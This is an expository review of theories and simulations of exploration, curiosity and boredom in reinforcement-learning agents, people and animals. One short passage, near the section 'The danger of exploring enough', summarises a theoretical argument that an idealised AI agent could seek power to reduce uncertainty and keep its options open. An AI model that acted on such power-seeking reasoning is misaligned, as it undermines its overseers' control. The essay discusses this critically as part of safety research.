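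Count bonuses can substitute for perfect planning and take less computation, because the agent can plan as if its current estimates were correct and still explore because of the bonus. Let N be the number of times the agent has tried an action in a given state. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, proved that with a bonus of β/√N, an agent in a world with finitely many states will, with high probability, act almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps. That number grows only polynomially with the size of the world. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, proved that a bonus proportional to 1/N lets an agent perform nearly as well as the perfect planner after a similarly limited time.

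Kolter and Ng also showed that no 1/N bonus can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, a result that Bellemare and colleagues cite. A 1/N bonus can still make an agent do about as well as a perfect planner with the same initial beliefs, because that planner may itself never find the best policy.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) works through an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, if that step ever comes. The agent starts with a probability of ½ that it never comes and ¼ that the action gives 1 from the start, with the rest spread thinly over later steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth an average of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.59 per step, against 0.5 for never trying it, so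 a perfect planner explores early. But if it tries the action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the action never gives a reward is 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying for good. If the action starts giving 1 at step 500, the agent never finds out, even though its choices were optimal given its beliefs.

The most general perfect planner is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight, but it is impossible to compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI explores only where it expects exploration to be useful and stops once it is sufficiently certain, unlike an agent with a novelty bonus. AIXI earns the highest reward averaged over all those environments, but not the highest in each one. With badly chosen initial weights, it may never come to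 act optimally, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Extra exploration can fix this, so even an ideal reward-seeker can benefit from exploring more than it expects to be useful. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one possible world at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that world were real.

### A limited agent with a different reward

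In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) treat Kolter and Ng's bonus as an example of a broader idea. Designers usually reward an agent for exactly what they want it to achieve, but if the agent cannot plan perfectly, they may get more of what they want by rewarding something else.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, state the idea in evolutionary terms. A fitness function F scores an agent's whole life, for instance by the number of worms it eats. The agent never sees this score and learns from a reward function *r*. The optimal reward function is the one whose learner ends up with the highest average fitness:

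r* = argmax_r E[F(h)]

Here *h* is the history of a lifetime, and the average is over the environments the agent might be born into. A reward based only on fitness is among the candidates, so r* can never do worse than that reward. This does not yet show that r* can do better.

In one simulation, a bird lives on a grid of nine squares arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can't see a worm until it stands on the same square. It counts what has followed each action on each square, builds a model from the counts, and uses the model to plan with no limit on how far ahead it looks. Its reward is a weighted sum of two quantities. The first is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 − 1/c, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took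 this action on this square, so it is close to 1 for actions the bird hasn't taken there recently.

When rewarded only for eating, the bird ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The best weights that Singh and colleagues found were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for actions not taken recently, and with these the bird ate 408.7. The bird did so badly when rewarded only for eating because its model makes predictions from its present square alone. After eating at the end of a corridor, the bird expects food there again and gets stuck. The model is just as wrong under the best reward, but the reward for actions not taken recently keeps the bird moving systematically through the corridors.

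This is consistent with the argument about perfect planners. Sorg and colleagues ran the same task for 200,000 steps and added a planner that keeps track of which corridors it has checked since its last meal. It ate 0.115 worms per step without a reward for neglected actions, against 0.075 for the limited bird with its best reward. They also let the bird see the worm but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. The extra reward helped most at intermediate depths, where it sometimes helped as much as planning two more steps ahead. At a depth of eight, enough to reach the worm from anywhere, it didn't help. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, the benefit of a separate reward disappears as an agent's limits are removed.

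A useful reward can steer an agent away from what it cannot predict. In another of their worlds, the bird's sensors could not distinguish two neighbouring squares in the middle of the grid, so its model kept making wrong predictions there. The best reward included a large penalty for entering places where predictions had recently gone wrong, and only a small bonus for rarely tried actions. It sent the bird the long way round those squares, whereas a reward for prediction error would have drawn the bird to them. The bird's intake rose from 0.014 to 0.090 worms per step, almost the best possible.

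An intrinsic reward can also encourage behaviour whose benefit comes much later. Singh and colleagues put an agent in a larger grid with two boxes that held no food for the first half of its life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalised opening a box slightly less than the other things a hungry agent could do, so the agent had already practised opening boxes when the food arrived. Agents with some other reward functions opened the boxes even more often but ate less, because they didn't stop to eat. In both studies the researchers chose the candidate features themselves, and included recency because they expected it to produce systematic exploration. The simulations therefore show that a built-in reward for neglected actions can benefit an agent, but not that natural selection would produce one.

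If the best reward depends on the agent's limits, it also depends on the world. Dubey and Griffiths (2020), in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity Through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, use this to explain why some experiments find that people prefer what is new and others that they prefer what is moderately familiar. In their model, knowledge about a thing is valuable in proportion to the probability *p* of needing it later. Confidence in one's knowledge grows with exposure *h*, quickly at first and then more slowly, for instance as 1 − e^(−h). The benefit of one more exposure is then

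p · e^(−h)

If everything is equally likely to come up again, *p* is constant, the benefit is greatest at zero exposure, and a rational learner seeks novelty. But in many environments, a learner is more likely to need what it has already met often. If *p* rises in proportion to exposure, *h*, the benefit is proportional to h · e^(−h), which is 0 for something never met, peaks at 0.37 when h = 1, and falls to 0.15 when h = 3. A rational learner then prefers things it partly knows. On this account curiosity is derived, because the learner does not ultimately seek novelty or intermediate familiarity for its own sake. The account assumes that the learner has some sense of *p*, which is hardest to judge for something it has never met.

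### Does the dislike of repetition reduce to exploring well?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) argues that human boredom is more than a device for efficient exploration. Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and rationality, accepts that natural selection gave people boredom because it made them explore as well as exploit. But he argues that people now want variety for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex while using birth control.

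His main argument concerns an imaginary agent that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Early on, it devotes much of its resources to searching for better methods. As the search yields less, it shifts more and more resources to production and repeats the best known method indefinitely, without anything like boredom. The perfect planner in Cohen and colleagues' example behaves the same way after its failed attempt at step 100. So an agent doesn't acquire a lasting preference for variety just by facing a choice between exploring and exploiting.

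Yudkowsky also tries to say which repetitions ought to bore us. He thinks we should get bored of playing one level of a video game forever, even if the colours change slightly each time, but not of breathing or of changing our minds in response to evidence. The variety he values lies between these extremes and consists of insights that are new to a person. He concedes that human boredom probably responds to cruder features, such as predictability and perceived effort, but he is asking how boredom should work in the long run.

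One reader of the essay objected that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and that the novelty they do want, such as a new car, is a sign of status and teaches them nothing. Another replied that such lives look repetitive only from a distance, since these people don't eat the same meal or watch the same film every day. That may be right, but if a different dinner counts as variety, people need something much shallower than new insight.

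The other objection was that any efficient searcher avoids repeating itself while most options are unexplored. On this view, the paperclip maker stops searching only because it has run out of places worth searching, so its example would not show that boredom is more than a useful tool. The objection is correct about the early stage of a search, which could last a very long time in a world as rich as ours, but it doesn't answer the argument about what happens afterwards. If a person still wanted a change when certain that nothing better could be found, efficient exploration could not explain that desire.

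The bird with the recency reward shows how both sides could be partly right. Its designer rewards neglected actions because doing so brings in more worms. But if the worms always appeared in the same corridor, the bird would still be drawn to the others, because an action it has not taken for ten steps earns 0.89 and a worm only 0.147. As in Barto's evolutionary argument, the designer uses this reward as a means to an end, but the bird seeks out neglected actions for their own sake. If evolution shaped people in a similar way, Yudkowsky is right that they would still get bored even after boredom stopped being useful.

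The essay doesn't establish that evolution did so. A commenter observed that interest in a food or a pastime comes back after a break. A recency reward produces that pattern, whereas a count bonus never recovers. But in a changing world, old knowledge goes out of date, so an efficient explorer would also return to things after a while. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would need a setting where people know that nothing has changed and there is nothing left to learn.

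### Agents with no goal but knowledge

Some theories go further and do without ordinary reward. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, living things perceive and act to keep their long-run surprise low. The usual objection is the *dark-room problem*. A dark, silent room is extremely predictable, so an animal that minimised surprise should find one and stay there until it starved.

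Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) reply in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* that surprise is relative to the animal's own model, which includes evolved expectations about what sort of creature it is. An animal that expects to eat, move and stay warm would find a long spell in a dark room very surprising. If its model gives a day without food a probability of 1 in 100, such a day carries 6.6 bits of surprise, however little happens in the room.

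The reply explains why the animal leaves the room, but it gives the expectation of food the same function that a reward for food has in reinforcement learning, and a theorist can then explain exploration by adding an expectation of exploring. Later versions of the theory avoid this by having the agent choose actions according to expected free energy, which includes a term for the information an action should bring. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2021) argues that this term doesn't follow from minimising free energy in the future, and that the more natural extension of the principle discourages exploration. If this is right, the theory has assumed curiosity rather than derived it.

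Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* instead defines an agent whose only goal is to explore its world optimally. It keeps AIXI's beliefs about every computable environment but has no external reward and needs no teacher. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that this agent never has to balance exploration against exploitation, because it has nothing to exploit.

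The first version sought observations it considered improbable. This works in a world without chance, where an observation is unpredictable only if the agent doesn't yet know which world it is in. In a world with chance, the agent has the noisy-TV problem. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, placed a tile that emitted random signals next to the starting square of a grid. Two agents that sought improbable observations stopped exploring and kept watching the tile. An agent that sought information gain ignored it and explored normally.

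*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines that third agent. It chooses the plan that it expects to change its beliefs about the world most over its whole horizon, not just on the next step. Orseau and colleagues prove that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take, which AIXI need not do, and that it avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. It avoids them without being rewarded for staying alive, because an agent in a trap can make few further discoveries.

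However, this motive is finite, unlike a taste for variety itself. If the agent initially considers eight worlds equally likely, it can gain at most 3 bits of information on average, however long it lives. Cohen and colleagues note that the total is limited whenever the initial uncertainty has finite entropy, even if there are infinitely many possible worlds.

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) analyses a variant of AIXI and interprets one term in its formula as a reward for empowerment. The paper argues that power-seeking can arise directly from a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep options open, as well as from a wish to secure later reward. It applies this even to an AI scientist that wants only the truth. The argument rests on a formula for an agent that nobody can build, and the paper does not measure how strong the tendency would be in practice.

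### The danger of exploring enough

A perfect planner may stop exploring too early, so one might want an agent that is guaranteed to find the best policy eventually. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such an agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction.

Their theorem concerns *asymptotically optimal* agents. In any computable environment, the difference between the reward such an agent can expect and the most it could get from its present position shrinks to zero. Because the comparison starts from the agent's present position, an agent at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal if nothing it could do there would help.

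The proof relies on the fact that an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying everything. If it stopped jumping off a cliff after *n* jumps, there would still be a computable world that matches all its experience so far but in which jump *n* + 1 brings the highest possible reward forever. In that world the agent would fall short forever, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. It must therefore repeat every computable course of action infinitely often in every type of situation that keeps recurring. If one of those courses destroys it with a probability of at least ε each time, its chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 per cent, that limit is 37 per cent after 100 attempts and 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

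The agent escapes destruction only if it eventually has no recognisable opportunity left to cause it. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation because, they argue, an advanced agent in the real world could lose that opportunity only by losing many ordinary abilities too. They accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself.

The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that brings nearly the maximum reward forever. An agent that found one could stop exploring, since nothing else could be much better. The assumption seems mild, and the known asymptotically optimal agents get themselves destroyed or incapacitated even without this assumption.

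The demand for optimality in every computable environment is much stronger. An agent that meets it has to take seriously a world in which the thousandth jump is the one that brings a reward. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. A perfect planner can also decide not to try, and Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk isn't worth it. The theorem also assumes an unlimited future and doesn't specify when the disaster will happen, so an agent with a short life might well escape harm. It does undermine a common assumption in reinforcement learning theory, that an agent can get back from any state to any other. That assumption holds for a video game that restarts, but it excludes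 irreversible mistakes, which are the ones that matter most elsewhere.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor, such as a human expert, choose its actions. The more information it expects to gain, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of handing over control falls to zero. In a simple simulated world with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. But it may never discover a good action that the mentor would not try, and it is only as safe as the mentor's choices.

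## Mathematical models of boredom

An agent whose novelty reward fades will leave a familiar room even without a penalty for staying. Human boredom, however, is unpleasant and grows with time on a task. Both repetition and randomness can cause it, and people also feel it when they have nothing else to do. In one theory, boredom is the value lost by passing up other options. In another, it is a learner's loss of interest in outcomes it can foresee, and in a third, it is a general shortage of information. The theories differ on whether a bored agent ultimately seeks reward.

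### The cost of staying

Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 that mental effort feels unpleasant because the mind can do only a few demanding things at once. Continuing one task means giving up others, and the value of the best alternative is the *opportunity cost* of continuing. *When do we experience effort?* summarises the feeling of effort in this proposal as a conscious measure of the costs of continuing, above all the opportunity cost. An older theory, that mental work uses up a resource such as glucose, has trouble explaining why long arithmetic is more tiring than recognising faces, since vision accounts for some of the brain's largest glucose demands.

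In *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021) build on Kurzban's idea of opportunity costs, but object that a complete theory has to specify which alternatives create the cost and why it rises with time. In their model, boredom tracks the value of exploring other options in the world, while fatigue tracks the value of pausing to think.

They express the value of information from trying action *a* in state *s* as a product:

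VOI(s, a) = Gain × Need

Gain = E[Σ_b (π_new(b | s) − π_old(b | s)) Q_new(s, b)]

Need = Σ_{i≥1} γ^i P(s_{t+i} = s)

*Gain* is how much what the agent learns from an action will improve its choice each time it faces the same choice again. To calculate gain, the agent uses the updated values Q_new to compare its new policy with its old one for each possible result of the action, then averages the differences. *Need* is the number of times the agent expects to face the choice again, with later occasions counting for less. Information therefore has no value if it wouldn't change what the agent does, or if the agent will never face the choice again.

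Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with two options. One always gives a reward of 1. The other starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 on every trial, with equal probability, whether or not the agent is watching. After the agent has taken the steady option for two trials, the other option is at −2, 0 or 2, with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. If the agent tries it and finds a 2, it switches and gets an average of 1 more on each later trial. Otherwise it goes back to the steady option. The expected gain per later trial is therefore ¼ × 1 = 0.25. Trying the changing option gives up 1 on average, because its expected reward is still 0.

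| Trials away | Chance that the other option is better | Expected gain per later trial | Later trials needed for a look to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 2 |

If two trials follow the current one, the agent should stay put when it has been away for two or four trials. It should look when it has been away for six, because the expected gain of 2 × 0.59 ≈ 1.19 then exceeds what it loses by looking. If trials continue indefinitely and γ is 0.9, Need is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and looking is worthwhile after only two trials away.

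In the example, the steady option's reward stays the same and the other option's average reward stays at 0. Only the agent's uncertainty about the other option grows, and this makes boredom increase with time on a task in the model. Gittins's proof doesn't cover options that change while unused, and the formula is only an approximation. The formula includes the future value of what the agent learns from one look, but not the value of further looks.

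In this example, boredom depends on the agent believing that the world changes. If the agent knew that the other option would stay at 0, Gain would be 0 and it would take the steady option forever without getting bored. So the model fits the view that boredom is a tool for exploring well, and it does not include a desire for variety for its own sake, which Yudkowsky suggests people have.

The present task can also lose value as a person masters it, because it still offers reward but no longer offers information. Agrawal and colleagues treat boredom as a comparison between the total value of the present task, including information, and that of the alternatives. They suggest that *flow*, a state of absorption, occurs when a task is both rewarding and informative. They leave open whether curiosity is just the opposite of boredom or responds to different features, such as novelty.

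### Tired or bored

An agent can also improve its later choices without gathering new information. Someone who knows the rules of chess still has to work out which moves are good. When a rat rests, place-representing cells in its hippocampus fire in sequences that correspond to routes through its surroundings. Neuroscientists call this *replay*. Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed in 2018 that each replay updates the estimated value of an action, and that the benefit of a replay is also a product of Gain and Need.

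The new model adds the cost of the delay. Let B be the benefit of the best available replay, V the return the agent expects if it acts at once, and τ the time one replay takes as a fraction of the time one action takes. The agent should pause if

γ^τ B > (1 − γ^τ) V

Agrawal and colleagues estimate τ at 0.04, because rats replay routes at about 1,000 centimetres a second and run at about 40 centimetres a second. With γ = 0.9, a replay is worth the delay if it raises the expected return by more than about 0.4 per cent.

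In one simulation, an agent searched a maze for a reward. It did no replay on its first run because it didn't yet know of any reward. It then replayed a great deal, and stopped once its estimates were good enough to act on. In a smaller maze it replayed much less. If the urge to replay is felt as fatigue, a difficult task should be tiring while a person is learning it and become less so with mastery. Boredom should instead increase with mastery, because there is nothing left to learn from the task while uncertainty about everything else keeps growing.

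A six-hour experiment by Blain and colleagues gives some support to the distinction between fatigue and boredom. People who did hard memory and switching tasks became more inclined to take smaller, earlier rewards as the day went on, while people who did easy versions did not. If boredom caused this impatience, the easy group should have changed more. But the argument assumes that impatience measures fatigue, and the model predicts this only if waiting for a larger reward depends on mental processes that compete with replay. A result from Milyavskaya and colleagues fits less well, because a task designed to be boring raised people's ratings of fatigue more than one designed to take effort. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the rating scale was at fault, or that bored people let their minds wander and found this tiring.

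When Agrawal and colleagues wrote their paper, no experiment had directly tested whether fatigue tracks the value of replay. They propose disrupting the brain's offline processing, for instance with magnetic stimulation, and measuring whether people still want to rest. Preventing people from taking breaks wouldn't distinguish their account from a theory of depleted resources, which also predicts that people would get tired.

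Their last simulation blurs the line between the two states. The agent moved through a T-shaped maze whose two end points changed rewards at random every five trials. Its bonus for an end point it had not visited for N trials was

U₀(1 − e^(−kN))

where U₀ is the maximum uncertainty and k reflects how often the agent expects the world to change. Like the recency reward of the simulated bird, this bonus drops to 0 after a visit and then recovers. The agent earned most with a moderate k, so expecting too much change cost it reward, as did expecting none. It also kept replaying long after it had learned the maze, in order to plan its next visit to the neglected end. Agrawal and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether to call this fatigue or boredom, and speculate that it may correspond to mind-wandering.

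### A learner that foresees its own actions

Some agents try other options only because doing so may earn more reward later. *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (Yu, Chang and Kanai, 2019) describes an agent with no extrinsic reward. The algorithm's name combines *homeostatic* motives, which return a system to a settled state, with *heterostatic* motives, which push it out of one. The paper identifies boredom with the homeostatic motive and curiosity with the heterostatic one.

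The agent has two models of what will happen next. The forward model, P(s′ | a, s), predicts the next state from the present state and the chosen action. The meta-model, M(s′ | s), has to predict it without knowing the action, so it learns what usually happens given the agent's habits. Yu and colleagues compare the agent to someone throwing a ball and the meta-model to the catcher, who gradually learns where the throws tend to go. The difference between the two models is

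L = D(P(s′ | a, s) ‖ M(s′ | s))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Devaluation* is the training of M to reduce L. The term comes from experiments in which an animal that has eaten its fill of a food stops working for it. Here the agent has had its fill of an outcome when it can foresee that outcome without being told what it is about to do. The intrinsic reward is the *devaluation progress*, L before an update of M minus L after it, and the agent chooses actions to collect as much of this as it can over time.

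A simulated rat is at a fork whose two branches it knows perfectly. It has gone left nine times in ten, so M gives the left branch a probability of 0.9. After each turn, the probability of the branch the rat took moves a tenth of the way to 1. Another left turn raises 0.9 to 0.91, for a reward of log₂(0.91/0.9) = 0.016 bits. A right turn raises the probability of the right branch from 0.1 to 0.19, for a reward of 0.93 bits. The rat therefore goes right, and if it keeps going right, the reward shrinks.

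This differs from Schmidhuber's reward for learning progress, although both reward an improvement in prediction. The rat in the example has nothing left to learn about the fork. M is learning the rat's own behaviour, which the rat can always change. If the rat alternates between left and right, it receives about 0.15 bits a turn indefinitely, because each turn partly undoes what M learned from the last. With a fixed learning rate, the reward can therefore keep the agent's behaviour varied in a world it already knows. As in Schmidhuber's 1990 design, the "boredom" is only a loss of reward.

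Yu and colleagues tested whether this helps an agent learn how its world works. The agent moved around a square in which one point attracted it and others repelled it, choosing among 121 accelerations. It collected experience for 30,000 steps, then trained its forward model on that experience for another 30,000 steps without acting. The researchers compared six ways of obtaining the training data, with 128 runs of each. They measured error as a percentage of the largest distance between any two points in the test data.

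| How the agent obtained its data | Final error of the forward model |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced samples, with no exploring | 0.84% |
| Reward for devaluation progress | 1.24% |
| Reward for a fall in the forward model's error | 1.29% |
| Rewards copied from the devaluation agents, matched only by time step | 1.30% |
| Random rewards | 1.63% |
| Random movement | 22.15% |

Devaluation progress beat a reward for the forward model's own improvement by only about 0.05 percentage points, though the difference is unlikely to be chance. Agents with either reward explored about equally widely. The results for agents with copied rewards are the hardest to reconcile with the theory. Their rewards were unrelated to what they had just done, and they lacked the component that estimates long-run value, yet they did about as well as the agents rewarded for improving their forward model. Yu and colleagues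 take this as a sign that devaluation rewards are useful even when copied. It could equally mean that in this small world any reward of roughly the right size and timing keeps an agent moving enough to learn. Random movement did so badly because the attractor trapped the agent.

### Hunger and appetite

In *Boredom and curiosity*, Seiler and Dan (2024) propose a verbal theory, which they have not fitted to data. They compare boredom to hunger, which almost any food will satisfy, and curiosity to an appetite for something in particular. A patient leafing through a waiting-room magazine for anything to read is bored. If a headline raises a question and the patient turns to the article for the answer, the patient is now curious. This distinction closely follows Berlyne's between diversive and specific exploration, but Seiler and Dan also explain when each state arises.

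Some mathematical models of boredom draw on Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver. A message that repeats one letter twenty times has an entropy of 0, while one made of twenty different letters has 4.3 bits per letter. In these models, boredom arises when a person receives little information from their surroundings. Monotonous surroundings provide very little. Noise has high entropy, but the person cannot decode it into anything that changes what they believe. Curiosity, by contrast, arises from a gap in a person's knowledge, however much information the surroundings provide.

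Shannon's mathematics alone does not give this result for noise. A reader who clearly sees twenty random letters has received all 4.3 bits of each. Seiler and Dan can explain why the letters are boring only if "decoding" means updating one's beliefs, which makes the relevant quantity closer to information gain than to entropy. They also hold that what a person already knows plays only a minor part in boredom, which is hard to reconcile with ordinary cases. A film sends the same signal on the tenth viewing as on the first but can be more boring, and a lecture in Finnish is noise only to people who don't know the language.

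Seiler and Dan argue that nobody can be bored and curious at the same moment, because boredom feels bad and makes time seem to pass slowly, while curiosity feels good and holds attention. The two can still coexist as traits, and questionnaire studies have found correlations between them ranging from about −0.3 to +0.5. Seiler and Dan therefore predict that people who bore easily but have little curiosity will know a little about many unrelated things, while people who are curious but seldom bored will know a few subjects in depth. They cite a study of people browsing an online encyclopedia, in which some readers jumped between unrelated articles and others moved among connected ones. This pattern fits the prediction but does not yet test it, because Seiler and Dan infer the motive behind each style from the browsing itself.

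### Where the predictions differ

All three theories can explain why random material is boring, but in different ways. For Agrawal and colleagues, a random sequence has no Gain because seeing more of it wouldn't improve later choices. Until a person concludes that the sequence is random, though, it might contain a useful pattern as far as they know, so boredom should set in as they give up looking for one. Seiler and Dan expect boredom whenever the person cannot decode the material, whether or not it would be useful.

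In Yu and colleagues' algorithm, an agent watching noise it cannot influence learns nothing from knowing its own action. Once trained, the forward model and the meta-model agree, so the reward is zero. The same reasoning applies to anything else the agent watches but cannot influence. The agent would get little more reward from a good film than from white noise, though people react to the two very differently. Yu and colleagues' simulated world had no randomness, so they did not test how the algorithm responds to noise.

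The opportunity-cost model has more difficulty explaining boredom when no alternative is available. A person locked in an empty room has no other option to explore, so the value of information from alternatives should be zero and the model, taken strictly, predicts no boredom. But in an experiment by Geana and colleagues, people found a task more boring when they expected a more interesting one afterwards, although they could not switch early. Agrawal and colleagues recognise that this result is a difficulty for the model, and suggest that boredom may reflect the potential value of alternatives even when these are out of reach. That is plausible for a signal that evolved in animals that could usually walk away, but the model's formula does not include unavailable alternatives.

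Yu and colleagues limit their claim to agents that are free to act, and suggest that people who cannot leave a task may disengage from it. In an empty room, their agent would try new movements until these stopped earning reward, and would then have no preference about what to do. Seiler and Dan can explain boredom in an empty room most easily, because they treat boredom as a kind of hunger, and hunger doesn't go away when there is no food. Their theory also fits experiments in which people left in an empty room gave themselves electric shocks, since a shock is at least a change, although it is hard to see how it would improve a later choice.

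Seiler and Dan's theory, however, does not explain why a task becomes more boring when a better one is coming, even though the information in the task is the same. Geana's result therefore favours the view that boredom depends on comparing a task with its alternatives, while boredom in an empty room favours the view that it can arise without any. In a combined theory, people might compare the present with what they have come to expect from life in general, but none of these models includes such a standard.

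The theories also make different predictions about the end of a task. In Agrawal and colleagues' opportunity-cost model, Need shrinks as the remaining trials run out, so boredom should fade and disappear on the last one. On Seiler and Dan's theory, boredom should persist, because information is just as scarce on the last trial as on the one before. Boredom at the end of a work shift fits both theories, because the opportunity-cost model also counts the evening ahead as an alternative. A fair test would have to hold constant what people expect to do afterwards.

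## Experiments with game-playing agents and robots

A programmer can change an artificial agent's reward and keep everything else the same to see what difference the reward makes, which nobody can do with a person or a rat. Most early experiments of this kind compared one intrinsic reward with none, in a single world. They could not show whether another reward would have done as well, or whether the same one would have failed in a different world. Gruaz and colleagues varied both the reward and the world in their simulation study.

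### Six rewards in the same mazes

The program generates mazes by laying out a network of branching corridors and turning some points in it into small grid-shaped rooms. Each maze in the main set has 100 states, 64 of them in four rooms. Each of the five types of maze slowed down different agents.

| Type of maze | Special feature | Effect on the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | Novelty, surprise and information gain found new states about equally fast |
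| Sink | 50 extra one-way connections lead into one room | Novelty found new states fastest; agents seeking surprise or information gain often ended up back in the room |
| Source | 50 extra one-way connections lead out of one room | Novelty gave less accurate models, because the agent avoided returning to the room |
| Stochastic | Actions in one room lead to a random neighbouring state | Agents seeking surprise or maximum occupancy stayed in the room and neglected the rest |
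| Mixed | One room of each kind | Surprise and information gain had an advantage, because there were many actions to learn |

The rooms can represent activities as well as places. Gruaz and colleagues compare the sink room to scrolling on a phone, which is easy to start and hard to stop, and the source room to an airport.

The agents start with no knowledge of the maze, remember every transition and revise their plans after each step. The six rewards are novelty, surprise, information gain, naive empowerment, the maximum occupancy principle and *successor-predecessor intrinsic exploration*. The last favours a state that is easy to reach from the agent's current position but hard to reach from anywhere else, such as the far side of a bottleneck.

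The researchers scored each agent on the share of states it had not visited, the error in its model of where actions lead, and how unevenly it spread its visits. Each agent ran for 2,000 steps in 50 mazes of each type. The researchers tuned how strongly the agent favours the highest-value action separately for each of the 90 combinations of reward, objective and maze type, so a reward was unlikely to do worse than the others just because of a badly chosen setting.

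Visiting all states equally often minimises the average time before the agent returns to a state, which matters if food can appear anywhere. With 100 states, the agent returns to each one every 100 steps on average. If it instead makes three quarters of its visits to half of the states, it returns to those every 67 steps and to the others every 200, so the average over all states rises to 133.

Novelty-seeking agents consistently spread their visits best. Agents seeking surprise or information gain generally did best at finding new states and modelling the maze, because they favour actions they have not tried. For example, in a maze of 100 states, the formula for information gain gives 0.93 bits for the first try of an action that always leads to the same place, and only 0.08 for the second. The preference for untried actions helps an agent find side branches, but in a maze with a sink, many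 of those actions lead to the same room.

The layout of an environment can change which rewards work best. Gruaz and colleagues built mazes with one small sink room and arranged the other 96 states either in a line or in a tree. The rewards for novelty and for bottlenecks did best in the line, but in the tree they were among the worst at finding states and at building a model. An agent that seeks novelty sometimes takes a known route to a rarely visited state instead of trying a new action, so it misses parallel branches. Xu and colleagues had earlier found that novelty was the dominant drive in human exploration, but their environment was much like the line. Gruaz's group suggests repeating the experiment in a tree.

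The researchers then generated 135 variants that differed in branching and in the number and size of rooms. On average, information gain did best at discovery and model accuracy, and novelty at even visiting. They also tested agents that sought a weighted sum:

i = α × information gain + (1 − α) × novelty

With α at 0.5 or 0.75, these agents almost always did as well as the best single-reward agent, whatever the objective, and occasionally did better. One likely reason is that information gain leads the agent to try unknown actions early on, and novelty keeps it exploring after the information reward has faded.

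Gruaz and colleagues call this performance close to optimal, but they measured it on a scale where, in each variant, the best of the six single rewards scores 0 and the worst scores 1. A score near 0 means that the combination did about as well as the best of those six, and some untested agent might do much better.

The same pattern appeared when the agents had to reach an extrinsic reward. Information gain did best when the reward was there from the start, and when it appeared after 2,000 steps and the agent learned where it was. Novelty did best when the reward appeared late and the agent received no notice of it. The combination with α at 0.75 came close to the best score in all three cases. So an agent can become good at finding food by seeking only novelty and information. But none of these tests made the agents give up food to explore, so they don't show how large a bonus should be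 when the two conflict.

The agents' perfect memory and efficient planning are also a serious limitation. Sorg and colleagues' simulated birds needed different rewards depending on how well they could plan. Gruaz and colleagues note that people in complex environments seem to learn mainly without using a model to plan, and they leave open how the ranking would change for an agent that forgets.

### A robot on a play mat

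In their Playground experiment, published in 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner used learning progress as a reward for a physical robot. They put a four-legged Sony AIBO robot on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit with its leg. The robot could turn its head, crouch and bite, and swing a leg. It had no built-in information about what these movements did, or that biting and hitting had an effect only when aimed at the right toy. Oudeyer and colleagues also describe a version with a second robot that imitated the learner's sounds.

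The robot's program predicts the result of each movement. As data accumulate, it divides movements and situations into regions and tracks how fast its prediction errors are falling in each. It usually picks a movement from the region where errors have recently fallen fastest, and sometimes picks one at random. The researchers let the toys come to rest after every movement, so the robot could choose one movement at a time without planning ahead.

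In one run, the robot began by trying everything equally often. It then spent a period just looking around, followed by periods of biting and hitting in all directions, usually at nothing. After that it concentrated on how a toy moved in and out of view. It then started biting the toy that could be bitten, and later hitting the other one. Its designers had not programmed this sequence, or any reward for touching a toy.

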